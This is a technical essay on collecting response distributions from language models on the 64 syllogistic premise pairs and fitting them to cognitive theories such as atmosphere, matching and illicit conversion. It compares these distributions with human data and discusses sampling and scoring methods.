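# Fitting Cognitive Theories of Syllogistic Reasoning to Language Model Responses

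## The 64 premise pairs and how people answer them

A syllogism is an argument that draws a conclusion from two quantified statements, called premises. For example, the premises "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" imply that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are all chemists and none of them is an artist. Most people instead answer that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *Theories of the Syllogism*, pooled six sets of experimental data, in which 71% of the answers to this pair were "no artists are chemists", 11% were the equivalent "no chemists are artists", and only 3% were the valid conclusion.

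Psychologists have studied such errors since 1908, when Gustav Störring gave syllogisms to four people and recorded their introspections. Syllogisms appeal to researchers partly because the set of problems is small and fixed, so one person can answer all of them. By 2012 there were twelve theories of how people reach their answers, a number that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird called "a small disaster" for the field. Researchers can also give every problem to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, then tabulate its answers and check which theories would have predicted them.

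### Moods, figures and answer options

Each statement in a syllogism has one of four quantifier types, called moods and labelled A, E, I and O. The letters are the first two vowels of the Latin *affirmo* ("I affirm") and *nego* ("I deny"), so A and I are affirmative and E and O are negative. A and E are universal, meaning they concern every member of the first group, while I and O concern only some.

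A premise pair involves three terms. The middle term, b, occurs in both premises (bakers, in the example). The end terms, a and c, occur in one premise each, and the conclusion has to relate them. With four moods and two possible orders of the end terms, there are eight possible conclusions, and psychologists label each with its mood and its term order:

| Mood | Form | Conclusion from a to c | Conclusion from c to a |
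|---|---|---|---|
| A | all … are … | Aac: all artists are chemists | Aca: all chemists are artists |
| I | some … are … | Iac: some artists are chemists | Ica: some chemists are artists |
| E | no … are … | Eac: no artists are chemists | Eca: no chemists are artists |
| O | some … are not … | Oac: some artists are not chemists | Oca: some chemists are not artists |

The ninth option is NVC, "no valid conclusion", which experimenters usually word as "nothing follows".

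The order of terms in the premises is the figure, and there are four:

| Figure | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a–b | b–c |
| 2 | b–a | c–b |
| 3 | a–b | c–b |
| 4 | b–a | b–c |

This is the numbering psychologists use. Medieval Scholastic logicians numbered the figures differently, and their figures 4, 1, 2 and 3 are the psychologists' 1, 2, 3 and 4, so older tables are easy to misread. The name of a premise pair gives the mood of each premise and then the figure. The opening example has an E premise followed by an A premise in figure 1, so it is EA1. With four possible moods for each premise and four figures, there are 64 pairs.

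### Why 27 pairs have a valid conclusion and 37 do not

A conclusion is valid if it is true in every case in which the premises are true. By that test 27 of the 64 pairs support at least one of the eight conclusions, and some support as many as four. For the other 37 the correct answer is NVC. (Strictly, any premises entail infinitely many things, if only by repetition. NVC means that none of the eight simple conclusions about the end terms follows.)

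Two rules account for 28 of the 37 pairs with no valid conclusion. Two negative premises never yield a conclusion. If no artists are bakers and no chemists are bakers, the artists and the chemists could still be related in any way. This rules out 16 pairs. Two premises about "some" never yield a conclusion either, since the bakers who are artists need not be the bakers who are chemists. This rules out 12 more. The remaining nine pairs each have at least one "all" premise. In seven of them, neither premise covers every member of the middle term, which here is the bakers. The simplest is AA3, where all artists are bakers and all chemists are bakers, but they may be entirely different bakers. In the other two, AO2 and OA1, the "some are not" premise is about people who are not bakers, and the "all" premise covers only bakers, so it doesn't apply to those people.

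The count of 27 depends partly on convention. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) states the two assumptions behind it, that no term is empty and that conclusions may run in either direction.

EA1 depends on the first assumption, because "Some chemists are not artists" follows only if at least one baker exists. Aristotle took "all bakers" to presuppose that bakers exist. The universal quantifier of modern predicate logic has no such presupposition, and "all" in ordinary speech doesn't always have it either. For example, "All deserters will be shot" can be true in an army without deserters. If the terms may be empty, AA4, AE2, AE4, EA1 and EA4 have no valid conclusion, and only 22 valid pairs remain. NVC is then the correct answer to EA1, although psychologists score it as an error. Many experimenters avoid this ambiguity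 by telling participants that people of every kind mentioned exist, or by writing "all *the* artists", which implies it. Prompts for language models need to do the same, or some responses scored as errors will only reflect a different reading of "all".

The second assumption departs from the Scholastic tradition, which allowed only conclusions from c to a. Under that rule, the correct response to "all artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists" would be "some chemists are artists", and the conclusion nearly everyone draws, "all artists are chemists", would not be allowed. The rule would also reduce the number of valid pairs to 19. Since people draw conclusions in both directions, an answer key that allowed only one would misclassify many of their responses.

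### Two sets of human answers

Researchers usually use two datasets of human answers to check whether a language model makes the same errors as people.

The older is the meta-analysis by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird. They looked for experiments in which people had drawn their own conclusions from all 64 pairs, without a menu, and found six usable data sets. Five come from groups of 20 and one from a group of 56. The participants were students at Columbia's Teachers College (who supplied two of the sets, from a first and a second test), at universities in Milan, Florence and Florida, and at a high school in Florence. The instructions asked what followed necessarily, or what one could deduce with absolute certainty. For each pair, the published table gives the percentage of answers for each of the nine options. Theories have to fit this response distribution. The rows do not quite add up to 100,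 because a few answers were miscellaneous errors.

As Bertolazzi and colleagues report, the averages come to 44.63% correct on the valid pairs and 40.97% on the invalid ones. Averages hide most of what is interesting here, as a handful of rows from the table show:

| Pair | Premises | Valid answers | Correct | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | all bakers are artists; some chemists are bakers | Iac, Ica | 90% | Ica (71%) |
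| EI4 | no bakers are artists; some bakers are chemists | Oca | 15% | NVC (32%) |
| EA1 | no artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists | Oca | 3% | Eac (71%) |
| AE2 | all bakers are artists; no chemists are bakers | Oac | 1% | Eca (53%) |
| EE3 | no artists are bakers; no chemists are bakers | NVC | 76% | NVC (76%) |
| IA2 | some bakers are artists; all chemists are bakers | NVC | 12% | Ica (52%) |

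AI2 is the easiest valid pair and AE2 the hardest; among the invalid pairs, EE3 is the easiest and IA2 the hardest. The ranking is fairly stable from one study to the next. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird measured agreement among the six sets with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. They got 0.86 for the difficulty of the valid pairs and 0.64 for the invalid ones. People differ far more than the studies do. In two of the underlying samples, one American and one Italian, the best participant drew 85% of the valid conclusions correctly and the worst 15%. The pooled distribution therefore describes the group and may not match any individual participant.

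The newer dataset comes from an experiment that Ragni, Dames and colleagues (2019) ran on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and reported in *When Does a Reasoner Respond*. Each of 204 people saw all 64 pairs and chose among the nine options by pressing a key. The researchers then discarded everyone who scored at or below guessing level, which they set at twelve correct answers out of 64. This removed about a third of the sample and left 139 people for analysis. The cut probably removed people who were clicking at random, but it may also have removed some who were trying and reasoned badly, and whose errors would have been useful data.

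The 139 participants were right on 42.1% of the valid pairs and 36.5% of the invalid ones, close to the older figures. Every participant began with the same four valid pairs, AA1, AI2, EA3 and IA4, and the analysis excludes those trials as practice. All four are easy (at least 80% correct in the meta-analysis), so excluding them would lower the average for valid pairs. This may be why *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023), which compares Google's PaLM 2 models with the same 139 people, puts human accuracy on the valid pairs at roughly 50%. Whether a model "beats humans" on syllogisms can depend on which of these figures is used.

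The two datasets also differ in the task. Guessing is easier when people pick a conclusion from a list than when they write their own, and the list also shows them options they might not have thought of, such as NVC. Language models usually choose from a list, so the online experiment is the closer comparison, but the meta-analysis has the advantage of replication across several groups and two countries.

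### Regularities in the errors

Three patterns in these data recur in nearly every discussion of the theories.

The first is the figural effect: the order of terms in the premises tends to set the order of terms in the conclusion. IA1 ("some artists are bakers; all bakers are chemists") and AI2 are logically the same problem with the premises swapped and the end terms relabelled, and both conclusions with "some" are valid for each. Yet in the meta-analysis, 82% of answers to IA1 ran from a to c, as in "some artists are chemists", and 6% gave the converse. For AI2 the preference reversed, with 71% running from c to a and 20% from a to c. The effect also helps explain why EA1 is so hard, since people given premises in figure 1 tend towards a conclusion that begins with artists, and the only valid one begins with chemists.

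People are also reluctant to answer that nothing follows (NVC). This answer is correct for 58% of the pairs, but it made up only 29% of the answers that Ragni and colleagues collected, and eight of their participants never gave it. One explanation is that it feels like giving up. Participants gave it more often as the experiment went on, but on valid and invalid pairs alike, so they were not simply getting more logical with practice.

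The last pattern is that wrong answers scatter on some pairs and converge on others. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird measured the spread of answers to each pair by its entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of answers each option receives. Entropy is 0 bits if everyone gives the same answer and about 3.2 bits if answers are spread evenly over all nine options. Harder pairs generally have higher entropy (the correlation between accuracy and entropy is −0.52), as one would expect if people's answers scatter when they are unsure. EI4, with 15% correct, has an entropy of 2.50 bits. EA1 is an exception, with only 3% correct but an entropy of 1.52 bits, because most people draw the same wrong conclusion. Eisape and colleagues call such cases syllogistic fallacies.

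Scattered errors could come from tiredness or guessing, but errors that most people share must come from how they handle the premises, which the theories explain differently. An accuracy score cannot distinguish between these explanations. If one reasoner answers EA1 with "no artists are chemists" and another answers "nothing follows", both score zero. But the first may have just carried the word "no" over from the premises, while the second may have looked for a conclusion, found a counterexample to it and stopped there. EA1 alone cannot distinguish between all the theories either, because four of the seven whose predictions Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tabulated include "no artists are chemists" among the expected answers. Distinguishing between them takes the full set of 64 pairs, and a fit to answers from students or a language model should show which theory predicts the particular wrong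 answers, not just how many there are.

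## Collecting a response distribution from a language model

The human response distribution comes from asking many people the same question. A language model is a single respondent, so researchers get a distribution by changing the words in the problem, sampling the model's output repeatedly, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. These methods can give quite different distributions, and a theory that fits one may not fit another.

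Eisape and colleagues describe a protocol that covers every step from choosing the words to counting the answers. They applied it to four sizes of PaLM 2, using versions trained only to predict text, not on human preferences. Their June 2024 paper at a computational linguistics conference corrects a sampling bug in the preprint. The bug changed the results only slightly, but figures from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

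### Content words

The letters a, b and c have to be replaced with nouns. Eisape and colleagues chose 30 triples of occupations and pastimes with no obvious association, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. Combining each triple with each of the 64 premise pairs gives 1,920 problems.

The list isn't perfectly neutral. One triple is chemists, workers and painters, and because chemists are workers, "no chemists are workers" is false regardless of the premises. Some words also recur (riders appear in four triples), so the 30 triples are not fully independent tests.

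To study the effect of belief, Bertolazzi and colleagues used ten triples of nested categories, such as siameses, cats and felines. A model can answer such problems partly from what it knows about cats. When the correct conclusion was unbelievable, LLaMA-3 8B (a small open model from Meta) produced a believable one 22% of the time, and it made the reverse error 12% of the time. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) found that people and several models also accepted arguments more readily when the conclusion was true in the real world. The cognitive theories take only the moods and figure of the premises as input, so any influence of world knowledge will show up as poor fit.

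Nonsense words would remove the beliefs, but they can introduce another bias. Lampinen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, tended strongly to call every argument with nonsense words valid, regardless of its logic. Nonsense words may make less difference in newer models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) wrote 40 syllogisms and a nonsense version of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both versions the same verdict 99.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 75.6% of the time. Familiar but unrelated nouns therefore seem the best default, with a nonsense set as a check.

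### Prompt and answer options

Eisape and colleagues' prompt begins with an instruction to choose the conclusion that necessarily follows, or "nothing follows" if none does. It then lists the nine options in random order, followed by the two premises. It ends with "Let's think this through, step by step", which is meant to make the model write out its reasoning before it answers. This is called zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting ("zero-shot" because the prompt contains no worked examples).

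The prompt doesn't specify whether the terms may be empty, which matters for recent models. *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on the 24 classical valid forms, nine of which depend on the assumption that things of the relevant kind exist. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B agreed with traditional logic on 85% to 97% of the problems, depending on the language and on whether the subject term was empty. With the mode on, it reasoned at length before answering and agreed with modern logic on 91% to 98%. A model that follows modern logic will lose points on the five premise pairs that need the assumption unless the prompt includes it.

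The wording of the options also needs proofreading. In the prompt that Eisape and colleagues print, the Oca option reads "some are chemists not artists", which may be only an error in the figure. If the runs used the same text, the error would have affected the only valid answer to eight of the premise pairs, including EA1.

Shuffling the options stops a preference for one position from favouring any particular conclusion, but it doesn't remove the preference. Suppose a model picks whatever option comes first with probability *q*, and otherwise answers from its own distribution, in which option *i* has share *pᵢ*. With shuffled options, the observed share is

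(1 − *q*)*pᵢ* + *q*/9.

If *q* is 0.2, an option the model would otherwise never choose gets 2.2% of the answers, and one it would always choose gets only 82.2%. The model then looks less certain than it is, which matters when the analysis uses entropy.

### Three ways to elicit an answer

Eisape and colleagues tried three methods on PaLM 2.

**Generated answers.** The model continues the step-by-step prompt for up to 75 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and a program searches the text for any of the nine options. They drew 30 such samples for each of the 1,920 problems, or 57,600 per model, and discarded samples in which the program found no option. If *n(c)* is the number of detections of conclusion *c*, its estimated probability is

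P(*c*) = *n(c)* / Σ *n(c′)*,

where the sum runs over all nine options. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's response.

**Mutual-information scoring.** Here the model writes nothing. The prompt ends with "The conclusion that necessarily follows is:", and the researchers read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. Raw probabilities would favour short and common phrases, so they divide out how likely the option is without any prompt. In logarithms, for conclusion *c* and prompt *p*,

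MI(*c*; *p*) = log P(*c* | *p*) − log P(*c* | no prompt).

They then convert the nine scores into shares:

P(*cᵢ*) = exp MI(*cᵢ*; *p*) / Σⱼ exp MI(*cⱼ*; *p*).

Since exp MI is the ratio of the two probabilities, the method ranks options by how many times likelier the prompt makes them. For example, suppose the prompt gives "nothing follows" a probability of 0.02 and "no artists are chemists" 0.001, while without a prompt the two phrases have probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. The ratios are 20,000 and 10 million, so the method favors the conclusion by a factor of 500, although "nothing follows" had the higher raw probability. The correction is sensible, but the shares it produces are no longer the probabilities with which the model would give each answer. Leaving it out can be worse, though. When Lampinen and colleagues used raw probabilities with their usual instructions, several models classified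 every argument as valid.

**Separate validity judgments.** The model sees the premises with one conclusion at a time and the question "Is this conclusion valid given the premises". The same scoring compares the words "valid" and "invalid". For the prompt *pᵢ* that contains conclusion *cᵢ*,

P(valid | *cᵢ*) = exp MI(valid; *pᵢ*) / [exp MI(valid; *pᵢ*) + exp MI(invalid; *pᵢ*)].

This gives eight judgments for each problem. Dividing each by their sum gives a distribution over the eight conclusions. The response is the conclusion with the largest share, or NVC if no conclusion has more than a 50% probability of being valid.

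Dividing the judgments by their sum discards their absolute size. Eight judgments of 0.4 and eight of 0.9 both become eight shares of 12.5%, but under the 50% rule the first set means NVC and the second means that the model accepts every conclusion. NVC comes only from that rule and has no share in the distribution, so anyone fitting a theory to all nine options has to use the responses rather than the shares. The model can also accept several conclusions for the same syllogism, whereas a person has to pick one. For AE1, which has four valid conclusions, a perfect reasoner would give each of them a quarter of the distribution.

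### How the method changes the data

The results differ most on NVC ("no valid conclusion"). NVC almost never appeared in generated answers, and accuracy on the 37 premise pairs with no valid conclusion was close to 0%. Only the validity judgments produced NVC for a substantial share of problems.

| Method | Accuracy on valid pairs | NVC where it is correct | Correlation with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
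| Generated answers | highest | almost never | lower than with validity judgments |
| Mutual-information scoring | well below generated answers | rare | lower than with validity judgments |
| Validity judgments | below generated answers | often | highest |

Eisape and colleagues chose generation for their main analyses because of its accuracy, and noted that validity judgments were promising for future work. I expect the choice to matter a great deal when fitting theories, because a theory that rarely predicts NVC has an advantage on generated answers that it would lose on validity judgments.

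The validity judgments are not a neutral benchmark either, because the researchers chose the 50% threshold, and a 60% threshold would produce more NVC answers from the same model. The problem also occurs outside syllogisms. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared scoring methods on questions about implied meaning, and the answers to individual items changed with the method.

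NVC may be so rare partly because of the generation protocol. A reasoner usually reaches "nothing follows" only after trying some conclusions, and 75 tokens may be too few for that. The program also looks for the exact words, so it would miss "no conclusion can be drawn". Eisape and colleagues tried a prompt that repeated the NVC option near the end, but they reported its accuracy only for the 27 valid pairs, on which NVC is always wrong. Further training also matters, as Bertolazzi and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B recognised 0.83% of the invalid problems and the version trained to follow instructions 30.28%.

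### Greedy decoding with several answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable token. Each problem therefore has one fixed output, and they took no repeated samples. The model first wrote 50 or 70 tokens of reasoning. The researchers then added "So, my final answer(s) is/are:" and the model wrote 20 more tokens, enough for two or three conclusions. With this second step, conclusions that appear only in the reasoning don't count as answers.

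Letting a model give several conclusions shows whether it contradicts itself, which a single choice can't. In the step-by-step setting, 18.91% of the answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, contained a contradiction, compared with 1.09% for LLaMA-3 8B. But allowing several conclusions makes the data harder to compare with human answers. Pythia scored 31.11% on the valid pairs when an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one valid conclusion, but 16.30% when only its first conclusion counted. The first conclusion is the closer match for a fit to the nine-option human data. Each premise pair has ten triples, so each option's share of the first conclusions can only be a multiple of ten percentage points.

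### Three meanings of "the distribution"

Papers use "the distribution" for at least three different things:

- **Token probabilities** are the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next tokens after one prompt.
- **Repeated samples** are the shares of final answers when the model answers one problem, with one word triple, many times.
- **Top answers across triples** are the shares that result when each triple contributes only its most frequent answer.

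If the answer is a single token and the sampling leaves the token probabilities unchanged, the share of samples giving each answer is an unbiased estimate of that answer's probability, as *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) points out. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities, because temperature *T* replaces each token probability *p* with a value proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, so options at 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. When the model reasons before answering, this sharpening applies to every token it generates, and the effect on the final answer is hard to predict.

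The distribution of top answers can differ even more from the distribution of repeated samples. Suppose a model answers EA1 with Eac 60% of the time and Oca 40% of the time, whichever triple of words is used. Pooling all the samples gives 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Counting only the top answer for each triple gives 100% Eac and an entropy of zero. The model then appears always to give the invalid answer Eac, although it gives the valid answer, Oca, in 40% of samples.

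Eisape and colleagues describe this step in three ways. In the methods section, they take the most probable conclusion for each of the 1,920 problems as the response, which would leave 30 responses for each premise pair. In the results section, they sum "response counts" for each pair and normalise them. In the appendix, they take the conclusion detected most often "across content triples and samples", which would leave one answer per pair. The methods and results sections are most consistent if the analyses use the top answer for each content triple, but the results section is also consistent with pooling all 900 samples. The paper links to the mReasoner program but not to code for its own sampling, so it is unclear which method they used, and the choice directly affects any analysis of entropy.

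None of the three corresponds exactly to the human data, which mix differences between people with changes in each person's own answers. *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026) re-analyses an experiment in which people solved all 64 problems twice, a week apart. Such data can separate these two sources of variation. The changes within a person are the closer comparison for repeated samples from one model.

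### How many samples are enough

If *n* answers are independent, the standard error of an answer share *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a true share of 20%, this gives

- √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) = 7.3 percentage points with 30 answers
- √(0.2 × 0.8 / 900) = 1.3 percentage points with 900 answers.

With 30 answers, an observed share of 20% is compatible with a true share of about 6% to 34%. With the 139 people in the online experiment, the standard error is 3.4 points. Rare answers are a particular problem because an option that never appears in 30 independent answers could still have a true share of nearly 10%.

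The figure for 900 is too optimistic, because the samples come in groups of 30 that share a word triple. If something about surfers and painters pushes the model towards one conclusion, it pushes all 30 samples the same way. Let ρ be the correlation between samples that share a triple. The 900 samples are then worth only 900/(1 + 29ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of samples | Standard error of a 20% share |
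|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 1.3 points |
| 0.1 | 231 | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 58 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 30 | 7.3 points |

Fixing this requires more triples rather than more samples of the same ones. Using the same 900 calls for 900 triples with one sample each would avoid the problem almost entirely. For an existing dataset, a bootstrap gives a fairer standard error. Each of a thousand or so rounds draws 30 triples at random with replacement, keeps all the samples for each, and recomputes the shares. Each round should use the same draw for all 64 premise pairs, since they share the triples.

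Stopping early saves money but distorts the recorded share of each answer. Poddar and colleagues drew up to ten samples for each problem and stopped after five if all five agreed. That works well enough for a majority vote. But if a model gives the minority verdict 20% of the time, the first five samples will all give the other verdict in about a third of cases (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the record will show no disagreement. They also found that temperature had no significant effect on the accuracy of the vote, but this is little evidence about the spread of answers.

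### Parsing, and models that reason at length

An exact string match is easy to reproduce, but it ignores context. "Not all artists are chemists" contains the string "all artists are chemists" and would count as Aac, although it means Oac. A restated premise would not be counted as a conclusion, because neither premise contains both end terms.

Newer models often write far more than 75 tokens before they answer, so the rule for extracting the answer matters more. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied five extraction rules to five reasoning models, and both the extracted answers and the scores depended on the rule. In one case, different rules extracted different final answers from the same Qwen3-32B output. One of the five rules extracts only the contents of a labelled answer field, where the model is instructed to put its choice. This seems the safest option for syllogisms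 too, provided the researchers fix the rule before they look at any fits.

For such models, token probabilities are a poor substitute for repeated sampling. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) notes that the first token can mislead. The model may open with a phrase like "I believe" instead of an option, or with a word that only looks like an option, such as the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) adds that first-token probabilities don't measure the probability of the answer a model reaches after reasoning. Some providers also don't release token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, lists Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 among the models without them. The remaining method is to sample complete answers repeatedly,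 with a token limit high enough for the reasoning to finish.

Recent syllogism datasets don't always include the data needed to fit a cognitive theory. Poddar and colleagues asked 14 models for one-word validity verdicts, and *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a shared task with 960 syllogisms where the only answers are also valid or invalid. These answers don't show which wrong conclusion a model would have drawn. There may also be few errors to explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% of the verdicts right, making about eight errors in 1,920. Choosing among nine options is harder than judging one conclusion, so it may produce more errors, but researchers should count them before fitting a theory.

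### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Option-position bias | One position in the shuffled list gets well over a ninth of the answers | Reshuffle for every sample and record the order |
| Unparsed answers | The program rejects more samples for some premise pairs than for others | Read the rejected samples and report their share |
| Believable content | Answers to one premise pair shift with the words, towards conclusions that are true | Use unrelated nouns, with nonsense words as a check |
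| Truncated reasoning | Outputs stop at the token limit, and NVC becomes more common when the limit rises | Raise the limit until the shares stop changing |
| Memorised syllogisms | The model does better on well-known examples than on new words in the same premise pair | Write new triples |

Unparsed answers can also be recorded as verdicts. In Poddar and colleagues' published procedure, a tie counts as "invalid", so if the parser recognised neither verdict in any sample, the program would record the zero-to-zero tie as "invalid". Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted only 42.8% of the valid syllogisms, while the version without long reasoning accepted 88.9%. That may be a real bias towards rejecting arguments, but missing verdicts would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing the two requires the raw outputs.

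Memorisation is hardest to rule out for the examples that psychologists use most. Syllogisms about artists, bakers and chemists appear in published papers next to the human answers, and one of the triples in Bertolazzi and colleagues' set (humans, animals, mortals) is close to the textbook syllogism about Socrates. For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems and collected new human answers to them. New nouns are easy to substitute, but they protect only against memorised sentences. A model may also have learned the table of valid forms from a logic textbook, and changing the nouns won't reveal that.

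## Atmosphere, matching and illicit conversion

The simplest theories of syllogistic error use little more than the moods of the two premises. Woodworth and Sells proposed the atmosphere theory in 1935, and Chapman and Chapman offered illicit conversion as an alternative in 1959. These were the two standard explanations of why people without logical training accept predictable wrong conclusions by the time Stratton (1967) tested students in *Atmosphere and Conversion Errors in Syllogistic Reasoning with Contextual Material*. Revlis wrote explicit, rule-based versions of both in 1975. The matching theory came later, when Wetherick and Gilhooly (1995) argued in *Atmosphere, Matching, and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning* that it should replace atmosphere.

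### Atmosphere

According to this theory, the premises create an overall impression, and people accept a conclusion that fits it. Revlis's version codes every statement on two features. Quantity is plus for a universal statement and minus for one about "some". Polarity is plus for an affirmative statement and minus for a negative one. Written as (quantity, polarity), the four moods are

A = (+, +), E = (+, −), I = (−, +), O = (−, −).

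Two rules, which Bertolazzi and colleagues restate, then combine the premises one feature at a time:

1. If the premises have the same sign on a feature, the conclusion has that sign too.
2. If their signs differ, the conclusion gets a minus.

In other words, one premise containing "some" is enough to produce a conclusion containing "some", and one negative premise is enough to produce a negative one.

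In EI1, "no artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists", the premises are (+, −) and (−, +). They differ on both features, so the conclusion is (−, −), which is mood O. In II1, "some artists are bakers; some bakers are chemists", both premises are (−, +), so the conclusion is in mood I. The theory doesn't specify whether artists or chemists come first, so it predicts Oac or Oca for EI1, and Iac or Ica for II1.

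The atmosphere rule is often right by accident. A reasoner who used only atmosphere and tossed a coin for the term order would answer 56% of the valid pairs correctly, more than the 45% in the human meta-analysis. The rule's predictions include a valid conclusion for 22 of the 27 valid pairs, and the other five are valid only if the terms are not empty. The same reasoner would get none of the 37 invalid pairs right, because every pair of premises has an atmosphere, so the rule never produces NVC.

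### Matching

Matching is simpler still. People copy the mood of the more conservative premise, meaning the one that presupposes fewer entities. "No artists are bakers" doesn't presuppose any, so E is the most conservative mood. I and O tie for second place, and A comes last:

E > I = O > A.

For EI1, the first premise is more conservative, so matching predicts a conclusion in mood E, whereas atmosphere predicts O. For II1, both premises are in mood I, so the predicted conclusion is too. Like atmosphere, matching doesn't specify the term order and never predicts NVC.

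Because moods I and O tie, the rule allows either in the conclusion when one premise is in mood I and the other in mood O. This affects eight of the 64 premise pairs. But Khemlani and Johnson-Laird treated I and O as interchangeable everywhere in their list of each theory's predictions, so their version of matching also predicts "some artists are not chemists" from two affirmative premises, such as those of II1. They checked the list with the theories' proponents, so Wetherick and Gilhooly may have intended this, but a rule that people copy a premise's mood doesn't imply it.

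### Illicit conversion

Converting a statement means swapping its terms. This is valid for E and I statements. If no artists are bakers, then no bakers are artists, and if some artists are bakers, then some bakers are artists. Conversion is not valid for A or O statements. For example, all bakers may be chemists without all chemists being bakers.

The Chapmans proposed that people convert A and O statements anyway, because in daily life the converted statement is often true as well. In Revlis's version, people always convert them. The rest of their reasoning can then be sound and still lead to a wrong answer. For example, nothing follows from AA3, "all artists are bakers; all chemists are bakers". But converting the second premise to "all bakers are chemists" turns the pair into AA1, and "all artists are chemists" does follow. Conversion also explains the most common error on EA1, "no artists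 are bakers; all bakers are chemists". Converting the second premise gives "all chemists are bakers", and the two premises then imply "no artists are chemists".

If a reasoner can read every premise in both directions, the figure no longer matters, so each combination of moods has the same answer in all four figures. Where a combination has no valid conclusion in any figure, conversion can't create one, and the theory predicts NVC. This applies to 28 premise pairs, those with two negative premises or two premises about "some". For the other nine invalid pairs, conversion leads people to draw conclusions that don't follow.

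Conversion changes little when the premises contain no A or O statements, as in EI1 and II1. For EI1, all the conversions are legitimate, so the theory predicts the valid answer, Oca. It predicts Oac as well only if people also convert their conclusion. For II1, it predicts NVC.

The Chapmans' second idea was that people also infer that things with a property in common are probably the same sort of thing. If some artists are bakers and some chemists are bakers, then perhaps some chemists are artists. With this idea added, the theory predicts a conclusion in mood I for II1 and no longer predicts NVC for any pair of I premises. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird mention the second idea but leave it out of their list of predictions, so "conversion" in later comparisons usually means only the first.

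### Predictions for all 64 pairs

None of the three rules depends on the order of the premises, so the 16 ordered mood pairs reduce to ten combinations. The two sign columns show how atmosphere combines the premises.

| Moods | Number of pairs | Quantity | Polarity | Atmosphere | Matching | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4 | + + → + | + + → + | A | A | A |
| A and E | 8 | + + → + | + − → − | E | E | E |
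| A and I | 8 | + − → − | + + → + | I | I | I |
| A and O | 8 | + − → − | + − → − | O | O | O |
| E and E | 4 | + + → + | − − → − | E | E | NVC |
| E and I | 8 | + − → − | − + → − | O | E | O |
| E and O | 8 | + − → − | − − → − | O | E | NVC |
| I and I | 4 | − − → − | + + → + | I | I | NVC |
| I and O | 8 | − − → − | + − → − | O | I or O | NVC |
| O and O | 4 | − − → − | − − → − | O | O | NVC |

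Each row applies to every figure and both premise orders, and each conclusion mood includes both term orders. For example, the "E and I" row covers EI1 to EI4 and IE1 to IE4, and atmosphere predicts Oac and Oca for all eight premise pairs.

Deriving the predictions this way is safer than copying them from a published list. In Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's list, conversion predicts NVC for every IA, EA, EI and OA pair but a conclusion for every AI, AE, IE and AO pair, which are the same problems with the premises in the other order. For example, AE1 and EA2 are logically identical, but the list has Eac and Eca for AE1 and NVC for EA2. The most likely explanation is a clerical error. Elsewhere in the paper, they sort the valid pairs "regardless of their order" into AA, AI, AE, AO and IE, and these are exactly the mood pairs that have a conclusion in the conversion column.

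Bertolazzi and colleagues adapted the list for their study of language models and kept this column. Their version also adds errors to the matching column, where ten pairs without an E premise (OA1, OA2 and all the OI and OO pairs) have an E conclusion. Any fit that uses either list will inherit that list's problems.

### What people do

The strongest evidence against atmosphere and matching is that people often answer that nothing follows, which neither rule can produce. In the meta-analysis, that answer made up 41% of the answers to invalid pairs. Woodworth and Sells knew that atmosphere was incomplete. The effect was stronger for valid conclusions, so they argued that people must also use a separate process of inference.

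The theories also fail under time pressure, which should favour quick heuristics. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which people had ten seconds per pair of premises. On the invalid pairs, correct "nothing follows" answers rose from 50% in figure 1 to 57%, 70% and 86% in figures 2, 3 and 4. A rule that uses only moods predicts no difference between figures.

Another study they review used premises with "only", such as "only the authors are bookkeepers", which is equivalent to "all the bookkeepers are authors" but has a negative flavour. If people matched their conclusions to the impression the premises make, they should have used "only" often. They used it in 16% of conclusions when both premises contained the word, and in 2% when one did.

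People do seem to notice atmosphere, though. *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?* re-examined a finding that people like valid arguments more than invalid ones, which some psychologists had taken as a sign of logical intuition. In five preregistered experiments, the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for surface features such as atmosphere. They also found evidence that participants deliberately used these features to decide their ratings.

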